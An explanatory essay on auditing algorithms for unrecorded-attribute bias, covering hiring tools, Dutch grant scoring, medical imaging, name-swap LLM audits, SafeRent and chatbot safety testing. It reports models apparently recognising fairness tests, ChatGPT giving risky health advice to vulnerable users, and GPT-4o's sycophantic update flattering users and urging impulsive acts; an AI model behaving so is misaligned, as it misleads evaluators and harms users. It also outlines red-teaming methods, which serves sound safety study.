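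The combined figure satisfies the rule even though the warehouse job breaks it, and better odds in the office job do not help a Black applicant for warehouse work. Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately and, after correcting for the number of tests, found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 (10.6%) of the 772 positions with enough data. More than a quarter of Black applicants' applications were for positions with adverse impact on Black applicants.

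The company's records included the position, so this blindness was incidental, in Bajaj's sense, and anyone with the records could have split them by position. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of New York's published audits, so readers of those audits often could not make the same split. Race was also missing for about 60% of pymetrics' applicants, so the true figures could be better or worse.

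Splitting by position still doesn't reveal anything about unrecorded groups. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The label recorded whether somebody worked there, which is a rough guide to whether an applicant would do the job well. An applicant whose hand tremor slows her responses might look unlike the current staff, especially if none of them has a tremor. The model would receive her slow responses but not their cause, and impact ratios by race and gender would not reveal that cause either.

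### Enforcement in New York

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases in the same set. The comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department responsible. That department relied on complaints to enforce the law, and an applicant's complaint is one of the few ways for the city to learn about a harm that the required ratios do not measure.

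The department has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement in general from the department, which now has more money and staff. Stricter enforcement of this law should lead to more audits and fewer careless ones, but the audits would still measure only sex and race.

Even those two attributes may become harder to obtain. New York City's law uses the sex and race categories of the EEO-1, a workforce report that employers file with the federal government. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending the requirement to file it. The commission also plans to rescind its interpretation of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026, but no final rule had yet come out. Neither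 change would repeal the city's law, but employers that no longer need these categories for a federal report may stop collecting them, which would leave auditors with more missing data.

### The Dutch student grants

The Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) paid a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents, and some students claimed it while living at home. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO scored students with a simple set of rules to help decide whom to investigate, without recording the attribute that turned out to matter. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rules worked.

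The rules used the student's type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. DUO used a table to assign points for each combination of age and distance, giving more to younger students and those who lived closer to their parents. Students could receive up to 30 more points for mismatches in official records of their age, combined with how long they had lived away. DUO then multiplied the total by a factor for education, from 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training to 0.8 for university. A score of 60 or more meant "high risk".

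For example, a student aged 19 or 20 who lived between five and ten kilometres from home got 65 points. In the lowest levels of vocational training, this became 65 × 1.2 = 78, which was high risk. At university it became 65 × 0.8 = 52, which was medium risk. Human analysts then used these risk categories to choose students for investigation.

None of the rules mentions origin, and DUO did not record it. An auditor with all of the agency's files could have checked the arithmetic and compared age groups and types of education, but would have had no figures by migration background. The first signs came from lawyers and journalists, who noticed that many of the accused students had a migration background. A lawyer's clients are not a random sample, so their observations could not show how the scores affected students in general, but they identified the variable to look for.

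DUO then requested data from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which holds records of where people and their parents were born. The office supplied totals for students with each combination of education, age and distance, but did not release any individual's origin. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and published nothing for groups smaller than ten. A student counted as having a non-European background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. The totals confirmed the disparity. Students with this background were more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents, and the rules gave higher scores for both. The age rule alone would have given them slightly lower scores, because older students got fewer points and were more likely to have a non-European background.

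By then DUO had scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, where a neutrally worded rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The government announced €61 million in compensation.

The evidence does not show how often the scores were wrong. Measuring that would require knowing whether each student really lived at the stated address, but Holstege and colleagues had results for only 3,179 students whose cases DUO had reviewed by hand, out of almost 300,000 in the two years they studied. The scores had also influenced which cases DUO reviewed. Holstege and colleagues therefore compared how often students were rated high risk across groups, rather than error rates.

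### Clustering students without data on their origin

Several of these researchers belong to Algorithm Audit, the Dutch organisation that did the original audit using the origin data. To find out whether an auditor without such data could have found the problem, they ran a clustering program, which sorts people into groups by their recorded characteristics.

The program starts with all students in one cluster. At each step it picks the cluster whose ratings vary most and splits it in two, grouping students with similar characteristics. It keeps the split only if both new clusters are large enough and at least one has a high-risk rate no lower than that of the cluster it came from. It stops when no split qualifies. Because this process searches for differences, it would find some even in random data. The researchers therefore formed the clusters with 80% of the students and tested the differences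 on the other 20%, using a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests.

For 2014, the program divided 214,599 students into three clusters. Holstege and colleagues then used the totals from Statistics Netherlands to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

| Typical students | Number | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
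| At university, living far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| In higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| In vocational education, living near parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The differences in ratings also appeared among the students set aside for testing. The 2019 data showed a similar pattern across two clusters. In one, 17% of students were rated high risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 46% and 36%.

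The table also allows a rough estimate for the whole population. If students of both backgrounds were equally likely to be rated high risk within each cluster, about 28% of students with a non-European background would have had that rating in 2014, compared with 18% of the others. The real gap could be larger or smaller, because students within a cluster had different scores.

Holstege and colleagues regard the match between ratings and origin as evidence that the program works, and it did direct attention to the right students. But the program found that vocational students who lived near their parents had high scores, which anybody could have learned from DUO's scoring table, since the rules gave those students high scores. The clusters would be more informative for a complicated model with no readable table.

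The program could not show the connection with migration background because it had only the three characteristics. Two students with the same education, age group and distance always ended up in the same cluster, even if one's parents came from Morocco and the other's from Utrecht. If DUO's analysts had investigated only the first student, the clusters would not have shown the difference in treatment.

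Clustering also cannot distinguish justified from unjustified differences, since any useful risk score will rate some groups higher than others. Holstege and colleagues say that the program cannot establish discrimination by itself and propose it as a starting point for human experts. Those experts would have had to suspect that vocational training and a short distance from home were proxies for migration background, and then find someone who could check.

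Privacy law makes such checks difficult. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts collecting data on ethnicity, religion and health. The newer AI Act permits some use of sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues report that it is still unclear how the two laws fit together. The Dutch solution avoided part of the problem because the auditors needed only totals and never saw any student's origin. But it depended on a national office that already held the data, and no such office has data on who owes money to unlicensed lenders.

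### Hidden subgroups in medical images

A chest X-ray contains far more information than three characteristics on a form, but developers usually give it coarse labels. When one label covers several kinds of case, a model can do much worse on some of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) showed this problem, called hidden stratification, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

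One of their examples was pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In a widely used public collection of X-rays, most images labeled "pneumothorax" showed a patient who already had a drain. A model ranked a random image with the condition above a random image without it 87% of the time. The figure was 94% for cases with a drain and 77% for untreated cases, where patients had the most to gain from a diagnosis.

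The audit record contained the information, since a radiologist can see the drains in the images. The researchers found the failure by having a radiologist review the images and label the drains. An expert can also list likely subgroups in advance, or look for a pattern in a model's mistakes. Each method depends on the expert recognising what the cases have in common.

Later programs automate part of the search. *Domino* (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) uses a model trained on images and text to group cases that look alike and have similar errors, and then describe each group in words. The researchers tested it in 1,235 settings where they already knew which subgroup the audited model failed on. Domino identified the subgroup in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%.

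An auditor who runs such a program and finds nothing therefore has only weak evidence that no failing subgroup exists. Better programs can find failing subgroups more often, but only those that leave some mark in the data, as a chest drain does.

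## Changing one input and comparing the outputs

An auditor can run a counterfactual test without data on real applicants' sex or race, because the auditor invents the applicants. One pair of applications proves little, so the auditor submits many pairs, each differing in only one detail, and checks whether changing that detail shifts the answers in a consistent direction.

Activist researchers began running tests of this kind in the 1940s and 1950s, according to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Balakrishnan, 2022). In some studies, matched pairs of people applied for jobs in person. In correspondence studies, the applicants exist only on paper, so the studies cost less and the applicants are easier to match. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment was a correspondence study. Its 50% difference in callbacks was a gap of only about three percentage points, because employers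 called back few applicants of either race.

To audit a language model, the auditor puts the application into the prompt and asks for a decision. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) describes signalling a candidate's group either by adding a line that states it at the top of the CV or by changing the name. For names, *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses a pool of 320 American first names, 40 for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and gives men and women of the same racial group the same surnames.

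### Two name-swap audits from 2026

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made up four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model read one application at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a phone interview.

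Only the pairs with different answers reveal a preference. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, choosing the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The gap in callback rates is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. To check that this is not chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, where *b* and *c* are the two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

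The test statistic here is about 186, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A gap of 2.1 points is larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among human recruiters after sending about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies.

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models caused the reversal, but the experiment did not test this.

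Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models about job applications, loans and the urgency of emergency patients. Depending on the request, the model rated one case from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They also planted artificial disparities in the patient rankings to check that they could detect them. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less.

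One of their controls shows how easily an auditor can misread equal outputs. When four candidates had identical applications and names suggesting four different races, the models ranked them equal every time. But they did the same when the names all suggested the same race and sex and only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so an auditor could not infer from the ties how the models treated race. The models may also have recognised the test. When asked what such requests were for, they described 89% as checks for fairness or bias, even when only the hobby or neighbourhood varied. The ties disappeared once the researchers disguised the comparison by varying the quality of the applications. In these rankings, the first candidate listed gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any they found for race.

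Vohra and Ravikiran warn against treating their result as a certificate of fairness, partly because names were their only signal of race and sex. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that a résumé's prose can reveal a person's group even after identifying details are removed. Swapping the name leaves the prose unchanged, so a model that reacts to the prose will react the same way to both copies.

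### Equal outputs when the input is missing

Both audits could change the name because it was in the prompt. An auditor checking whether the clinic's program for predicting missed appointments handles bus riders correctly couldn't do the same, because the program has no field for transport. The auditor would run the program twice on the same file and get 10% both times, although the actual risk is 30% for bus riders and 5% for other patients.

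The two outputs would match for any program, good or bad, that cannot represent transport. An auditor could truthfully report that transport has no effect on the prediction, and a reader might find that reassuring even though the prediction should depend on transport.

A swap test can also miss a disparity that reaches the output through a proxy. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three White and three Black employees, all equally educated. A program predicts a salary above $50,000 for anyone in suburb A and a lower one for anyone in suburb B. Changing an employee's race doesn't change the prediction, so the program passes the test. But two of the White employees live in suburb A and only one of the Black employees does, so the program predicts the higher salary for twice as many White employees. The Dutch student-grant rules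 would also have passed, because they used distance from home and type of education but not origin.

Xu and colleagues propose holding fixed only the factors that ought to determine the outcome, such as education, and letting the suburb vary with race as it does in the population. They leave it to the regulator to decide which factors are legitimate. The method also requires figures on where people of each race live. It would not help with the bus, because it still works by varying something in the program's input.

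### The housing voucher in *Louis v. SafeRent*

In May 2021 a property manager in Massachusetts rejected Mary Louis's application for a flat because of her SafeRent Score. SafeRent Solutions calculates this score to help landlords choose tenants. Louis had a housing voucher, which meant a public housing authority would pay about 69% of her rent directly to the landlord. According to Fortune (2024), she offered references showing 16 years of on-time rent payments, but the property manager refused her appeal.

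Louis and another voucher holder, Monica Douglas, sued SafeRent and the property manager. Their *Amended Complaint* (2022) alleges that the score used evictions and credit history, including debts unrelated to renting, but ignored the financial benefit of vouchers. It says that vouchers pay more than 73% of the rent on average, and more if the tenant's income falls. It also alleges that using credit history gave Black and Hispanic applicants lower scores.

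If the allegation about vouchers is right, a swap test would have found nothing wrong with how the score treated them. Suppose two applicants for a flat at $1,500 a month have the same debts and no evictions. One pays the full rent herself. The other has an average voucher, so the housing authority pays about $1,100 and she pays about $400. If both stop paying, the landlord loses nearly four times as much from the applicant without a voucher. The program gives both the same score, say 480, and a landlord with a minimum of 500 rejects both. The plaintiffs' complaint was that the scores should have differed, but an auditor looking for unequal treatment of voucher holders would see two equal scores.

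How much they should have differed is harder to say. A voucher does not guarantee the tenant's own share of the rent or protect the flat from damage, and the case never went to trial, where this might have been tested. SafeRent (2023) argued that the plaintiffs had not alleged a significant statistical disparity caused by the company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* recounts that in July 2023 the judge let the housing discrimination claims proceed but dismissed a claim under the state's consumer protection law. That ruling decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a case.

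The two sides then settled. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.1 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers, and to change its practices for five years. For the "affordable" version of its score, it will no longer give landlords a score or a recommendation to accept or decline. For the "market" and "no-credit" versions, it will give them only if the landlord certifies that the applicant is not currently receiving a voucher. When it provides no score, the landlord gets the underlying information and makes the decision. SafeRent may use a new score for voucher holders if the National Fair Housing Alliance (a civil rights organisation) or another agreed body finds it valid for them.

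The certificate makes the voucher part of the process for the first time, although SafeRent does not have to check whether the landlord's answer is true. The validation requirement also specifies which group the outside examiner must study, so a new score could not pass based only on its results for tenants in general.

SafeRent denied any wrongdoing. The *Final Approval Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts states that the settlement is not evidence that the allegations were true or that SafeRent was liable. The case therefore illustrates how a tenant-screening score could miss a variable, but does not establish that SafeRent's scores were wrong.

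An auditor who already knows about vouchers can reverse the criterion for passing, so that the program fails if adding a voucher does not change the score. This is easier with a language model, because the auditor can add a sentence about the voucher to the prompt.

### Heckman and Siegelman's critique

Even when the auditor can change the input, the result may depend on which applications the auditor chose to send. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this problem with tests of human employers in 1993. They supposed that an employer hires anyone whose overall quality exceeds a cutoff. Part of that quality is on the résumé, which the researcher makes identical for both candidates. The rest is unrecorded and may vary more in one group than in the other.

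Suppose that unrecorded quality is normally distributed with the same mean in groups A and B, but with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The employer holds everyone to the same standard, so applicants with weaker résumés need more unrecorded quality to be hired. The cutoff for unrecorded quality is above the mean for a weak résumé and below it for a strong one. If the cutoff is *d* units above the mean and the standard deviation is σ, the share hired is 1 − Φ(*d*/σ), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

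| Résumé | Cutoff | Group A hired | Group B hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 unit above the mean | 16% | 31% |
| Middling | At the mean | 50% | 50% |
| Strong | 1 unit below the mean | 84% | 69% |

An employer who treats nobody differently because of their group can still appear to discriminate, and the direction depends on which résumés the researcher sends. With a weak résumé, only people with unusually high unrecorded quality clear the bar. The more variable group has more of them, so a researcher who sent weak résumés would conclude that employers discriminate against group A, the less variable group. The more variable group also has more people with unusually low unrecorded quality, who fail even with a strong résumé, so a researcher who sent strong résumés would conclude the opposite.

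*Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) concludes that paired tests can find discrimination where none exists and hide it where it does. Heckman applied this to tests from the early 1990s in which pairs of people applied for jobs in person. In Washington, employers hired only the White applicant in 19% of 241 tests and only the Black applicant in 6%. In Denver, the figures were 5% and 8% of 145 tests. Heckman argued that the pattern might reflect the level of qualifications the researchers had given their applicants, which such studies rarely report.

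Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, showed how to correct for the problem if a study sends both weaker and stronger résumés. A better résumé raises the hiring rate less for the more variable group, and researchers can use the gap between the two groups' increases to estimate how much more that group varies.

In the table, for example, group A's rates of 16% and 84% correspond to one standard deviation below and above the cutoff, so the better résumé moved the group by two standard deviations. Group B's rates of 31% and 69% correspond to half a standard deviation below and above, so the same improvement moved it by only one. Group B's unrecorded quality must therefore be twice as spread out. Once the researcher adjusts for this difference in spread, no gap between the groups remains.

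Now suppose employers do discriminate, and deduct half a unit from everyone in group B. Group B's hiring rates fall to 23% with the weak résumé and 60% with the strong one. A study that used only weak résumés would still find that employers favoured group B, because they would hire 23% of its applicants and 16% of group A's. Neumark's method would again find that group B is twice as variable, and then recover the half-unit deduction.

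The correction assumes that employers use a cutoff, that unrecorded quality follows a particular distribution, such as the normal, and that a given qualification adds equally to perceived quality in both groups. The last assumption fails if, for instance, employers discount degrees held by Black applicants. A researcher can only partly check these assumptions. With several qualifications, the researcher can test whether they all imply the same difference in spread.

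Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to the ten earlier studies that had suitable data. The evidence of discrimination in housing remained. In the job market, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. A raw gap in callbacks is therefore weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks, although these results do not show that the employers treated everyone equally, since an estimate can lose significance merely by becoming less precise.

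### Whether the critique applies to software

The problem arises because employers act on something the researcher does not control. In an in-person test, they may notice qualities in the applicants that are not on the résumés. In a résumé-only test, they may still have beliefs about how much each group varies. Neumark points out that if employers based their decisions only on the résumés, they should all make the same decision about the same pair.

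A program that receives only the application comes close to this, because the auditor writes every input and invented applicants have no unrecorded qualities for the program to detect. Any difference between the two outputs must come from the changed input, apart from random variation, which the auditor can measure by repeating the request. Hidden differences between the applicants therefore could not explain why GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names.

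The direction of the gap could still reverse from one profile to another. A model trained on past employees might have learned that one group's performance varies more, and might then favour that group among weak applications and the other group among strong ones. This would be a real effect of the name. Neumark notes that American rules do not allow employers to make such assumptions about race or sex. An auditor who tested only weak applications would find the effect but get its direction wrong for strong ones. It therefore matters how many kinds of application an audit covers. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 basic profiles in each of their three fields, which they acknowledge is few.

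The original critique applies in full when a program adds information the auditor did not write, such as a credit file it looks up, or when a recruiter interviews the people the program selects. It also applies to any conclusion about how well a program treats equally able people, because real applicants have qualities that no form records.

### Whether race or sex can change alone

Some scholars object to the idea of changing only a person's race or sex. An auditor might take the résumé of a woman called Emma, who spent two years at home with a baby, and change only the name, to James. Employers may read two years at home differently for a father than for a mother, so the new name also changes what the gap means. If the auditor removes the gap to make James a more typical male applicant, the two résumés differ in more than the name.

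In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is a social category that consists partly of how people live and how others treat them, so it cannot change while a person's other characteristics stay fixed. Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the argument to software in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Researchers often draw diagrams in which sex causes other things, such as a person's choice of subject at university, and assume they can change one part of the diagram without disturbing the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a given society. Enouen, Sun and Liu also note in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023) that researchers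 often consider it unreasonable to intervene directly on such an attribute.

The best reply to the objection that an experiment cannot change a person's race is that a name-swap test changes only the name. James Greiner and Donald Rubin argued in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011) that researchers should study how decision-makers respond to the race they perceive, which an experiment can vary. An auditor can change the name a program receives and check whether the output changes.

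This reply works well when the outputs differ. If a program rejects an application under one name and accepts it under another, something is wrong, whatever race is. The objection still affects how to describe the fault because, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge, names also suggest social class and foreignness.

An auditor learns much less when the outputs match. A match shows that changing the name made no difference while everything else on the form stayed the same, including details that race or sex may have shaped, such as a suburb or a career gap. If SafeRent's score did not use names, changing Louis's name would not have changed her credit history or her score, and the score would still have given her voucher no weight.

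## Red-teaming and scenario tests of language models

A tenant-screening score may have no field for a housing voucher, but a tenant can mention one to a chatbot. When a language model lacks a fact about the user, it is usually because the user did not type it. Auditors test these models by red-teaming or with scenario tests, in which they give the model a fixed set of invented requests and score the replies. In both methods, the auditor plays the user and so decides what information the model receives.

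### How a red-team exercise runs

A red team first chooses the harms to look for, such as instructions for making a poison, leaked personal data or dangerous medical advice. Its members write prompts that might produce those harms, or have another language model write them, and continue the conversation if the first reply is harmless. Someone judges each reply, and the team reports its findings to the developer, usually with the number of successful attempts.

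In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI assistance helps with red-teaming. They had 71 people attack a chatbot for online shoppers, both unaided and with AI programs that suggested prompts, flagged possible failures and drafted the report. The average success rate of the attacks rose from 4.0% unaided to 14.2% with assistance. The suggested prompts led individual testers to try a wider range of attacks, though they could also narrow what a tester tried next. Testers often accepted the flags and drafts with few changes. This is a concern because, as Park and colleagues point out, whether a reply is harmful depends on who asked and what that person will do with the answer.

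Developers can also automate the whole exercise by having models write the attacks and score the replies. This makes thousands of attempts practical, but Park and colleagues warn that automated tests miss harms specific to one field and may share the blind spots of the model under test. If neither the attacks nor the scoring criteria mention insulin, a run ten times as long probably won't change that.

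Red-teaming results are usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce a harmful reply, but *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, finds no clear method for measuring it. Suppose a team sends each of 100 prompts to a chatbot ten times, and 20 of the prompts produce one harmful reply each. The rate is 2% if the team counts replies (20 of 1,000) and 20% if it counts prompts. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users come to harm, because the team chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble.

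### A safe reply to an invented user

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for a three-day fasting plan, and it produces a sensible one, with reminders to drink water and to stop if she feels faint. A judge marks the reply safe, which is correct for most people. The same plan could cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar in someone who injects insulin, but the test misses this because the tester invented a user with no medical history.

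A red-teamer could invent a user who has diabetes, but she would probably mention the diabetes in the prompt, since that is the easiest way to see whether the model takes it into account. This doesn't test how the chatbot treats users who leave it out, and they are the ones at risk. A real user might also have mentioned it three weeks earlier, in a conversation about packing for a holiday. A test that starts from an empty chat and ends after one reply doesn't include that history.

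Many safety tests focus on malicious users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety tests that could block a launch at that time mostly concerned direct harm by such users, although the company also tested answers about suicide and health. A judge who has only the text can recognise the danger when somebody asks how to make a poison, but not when somebody who takes insulin asks for a fasting plan without mentioning it.

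### Scoring the same reply twice

Researchers can measure what such a judge misses by having it score the same reply twice, once from the text alone and once with a description of the person who asked. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) did this with answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. They based the questions on Reddit posts but removed all personal details.

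People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, describing each by 14 characteristics such as income and debt. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little social support. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, judged the replies. It rated how likely and how severe any harm would be and how good the reply's safeguards were, and combined these ratings into a score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

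Replies scored about 5 ("safe") when the judge saw only the text. When the judge also had the profile of a highly vulnerable client, the score fell to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For clients of medium vulnerability, it fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on money questions. For clients of low vulnerability, it stayed at 5 or rose towards 6. The text-only score therefore overstated safety most for highly vulnerable clients.

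Some scores rose, so o3 did not simply mark every reply down once it had a profile. It may still have been too harsh whenever a profile mentioned illness and poverty. Kempermann and colleagues did not compare its scores with those of doctors or financial advisers, and they trusted the direction of the change more than its size.

Tests with invented clients also don't show how often real users are in such a position. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations, 15,555 of them about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the replies on the scale that Kempermann and colleagues used, and the researchers called a conversation high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or less. Judged from the text alone, 21% to 26% of health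 conversations in each country were high-risk.

For 5,657 of the conversations, the user had revealed something relevant to health in an earlier chat. The researchers compiled those facts into a profile and had Gemini score the replies again.

| Country | Conversations scored twice | High-risk from the text alone | High-risk with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
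| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% |

The judge first rated 29 of every 100 Indian conversations high-risk. With the profile, it moved about 18 of the other 71 into the high-risk group and about three of the 29 out of it, bringing the total to 44. Inconsistent scoring alone would also move conversations in both directions, but the total would stay roughly the same. In each country, about a quarter of the conversations that the judge had first rated low-risk became high-risk.

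Conversations about fitness and lifestyle changed most. Their high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, and they went from among the safest to among the riskiest. Advice to lift heavy weights is harmless for most people but not for someone who has just had surgery, so a judge who imagines an average user will approve it.

The profiles also revealed a difference between age groups. In the text-only scores, age had little or no relation to risk, so an auditor who broke the scores down by age would have found almost nothing. With the profiles, conversations of users aged 36 or over were 1.46 times as likely to move into the high-risk group as those of users aged 18 to 25, after adjusting for the type of question and the first score. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute the gap to what the older users had disclosed, which included more chronic illness and medication, rather than to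 any difference in how ChatGPT treated them.

In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the user had usually already typed the relevant fact, such as an ulcer, an operation or suicidal thoughts, in the same conversation or an earlier one. ChatGPT had used such details to adjust its tone and content without adding warnings or suggesting a doctor. An auditor can reduce this part of the problem by giving the judge the user's history, though this reduces the user's privacy. The model may not always have had that history, because the conversations go back to December 2022 and a chatbot with no memory of earlier chats receives only the current one.

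The method cannot detect facts that the user never typed. If the man has not mentioned his insulin in any conversation, his profile doesn't contain it, and his fasting plan scores as well the second time as the first. The increase of 13 to 17 points is therefore an estimate of what judges miss by ignoring facts in the profile. The study gives no estimate for facts missing from it, which may be either more or less common.

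The figures have other weaknesses. The participants were paid online workers, mostly young men in India and Pakistan, and the conversations with profiles were riskier than average even before the second scoring. One researcher read 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk on the text alone and found a specific fault in each, but a reader who knows the judge has flagged a conversation is likely to find a fault. The researchers did no comparable check on the scores with profiles and had no information about whether anyone came to harm.

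Newer models did not do better during the study. The text-only high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, though it fell back with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The rise may reflect changes in the models or in the questions people asked them, and the researchers could not fully separate the two. The data end in February 2026 and so exclude later models.

### Whether users supply the missing fact

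The invented user with no history would be unrealistic if real users mention the important facts without prompting. Kempermann and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, adding one, three or five facts from a client's profile to the question and collecting new replies. In one version they added the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice, and in the other the facts that regular chatbot users, 100 for each topic, said they would be most likely to mention.

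For highly vulnerable clients, disclosure raised the score with the profile from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from the text alone. The choice of facts made no significant difference because the two rankings were so similar. On average, their top five lists shared 4.5 facts for health topics and 3.75 for money.

That overlap suggests that users can tell which facts matter when they are given a list of 14 to rank, but seeing the list reminded them of those facts. The man who wants to fast has no such list, and if he thinks of fasting as a matter of willpower, he may not connect it with his insulin.

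Part of the remaining gap presumably came from the nine facts still missing from the prompt. A model can also receive a fact and make poor use of it. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gave language models a profile of the user along with the request, and every model still failed its test of whether replies were safe for that user. Those models are now old. In the more recent *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), eight models that handle both images and text gave much safer replies on all five of the study's measures when they had the user's background. Without it, none could reliably infer a hidden vulnerability from the picture and the conversation. The test's design accounts for part of that improvement, because one measure was how well the reply suited the individual, and a model can't suit its reply to a background it hasn't received.

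### Asking the user

Unlike the clinic's program, a chatbot can ask for missing information. Asking "Do you have any medical conditions, or take any medicines?" would reveal the user's insulin use even if neither the developer nor the auditor had ever thought of it. This weakens the case that a language model cannot learn about a user's unstated circumstances. But the question would not reveal an illness the user doesn't know about, and a chatbot that questioned everybody before every answer would be tiresome to use.

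There is little evidence on how often models ask users for missing information. MINT Research's *Alignment Failures and Control* (2026) mentions VERA-MH, a benchmark from the company Spring Health that scores chatbots on detecting suicide risk, asking follow-up questions, and guiding people to human care. A chatbot could score well on it and still not ask about medicines before writing a fasting plan. Kempermann and colleagues tested single exchanges, so a model that replied with a question never got an answer.

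An auditor could test whether a model asks for facts it needs by simulating users who reveal them only when asked. Suppose 100 simulated users request a fasting plan, and each has a condition that makes fasting dangerous. The model asks about health in 40 conversations and, after hearing the answer, withdraws or changes the plan in 30. The other 70 users still get a dangerous plan, 60 because the model didn't ask and 10 because it asked but didn't take enough account of the answer. These two faults need different fixes, but a score based only on the final reply wouldn't distinguish them. The auditor would still have to choose the conditions, so the test might miss the model's failure to ask about something else.

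### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too readily and tried too hard to please them. According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI ran the pre-release tests itself, but an external auditor who had only the scores would have had the same reasons to approve the update.

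OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies with several reward signals and adjusting the models towards higher-scoring replies. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-up records only that the user liked a reply, which may not have helped them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

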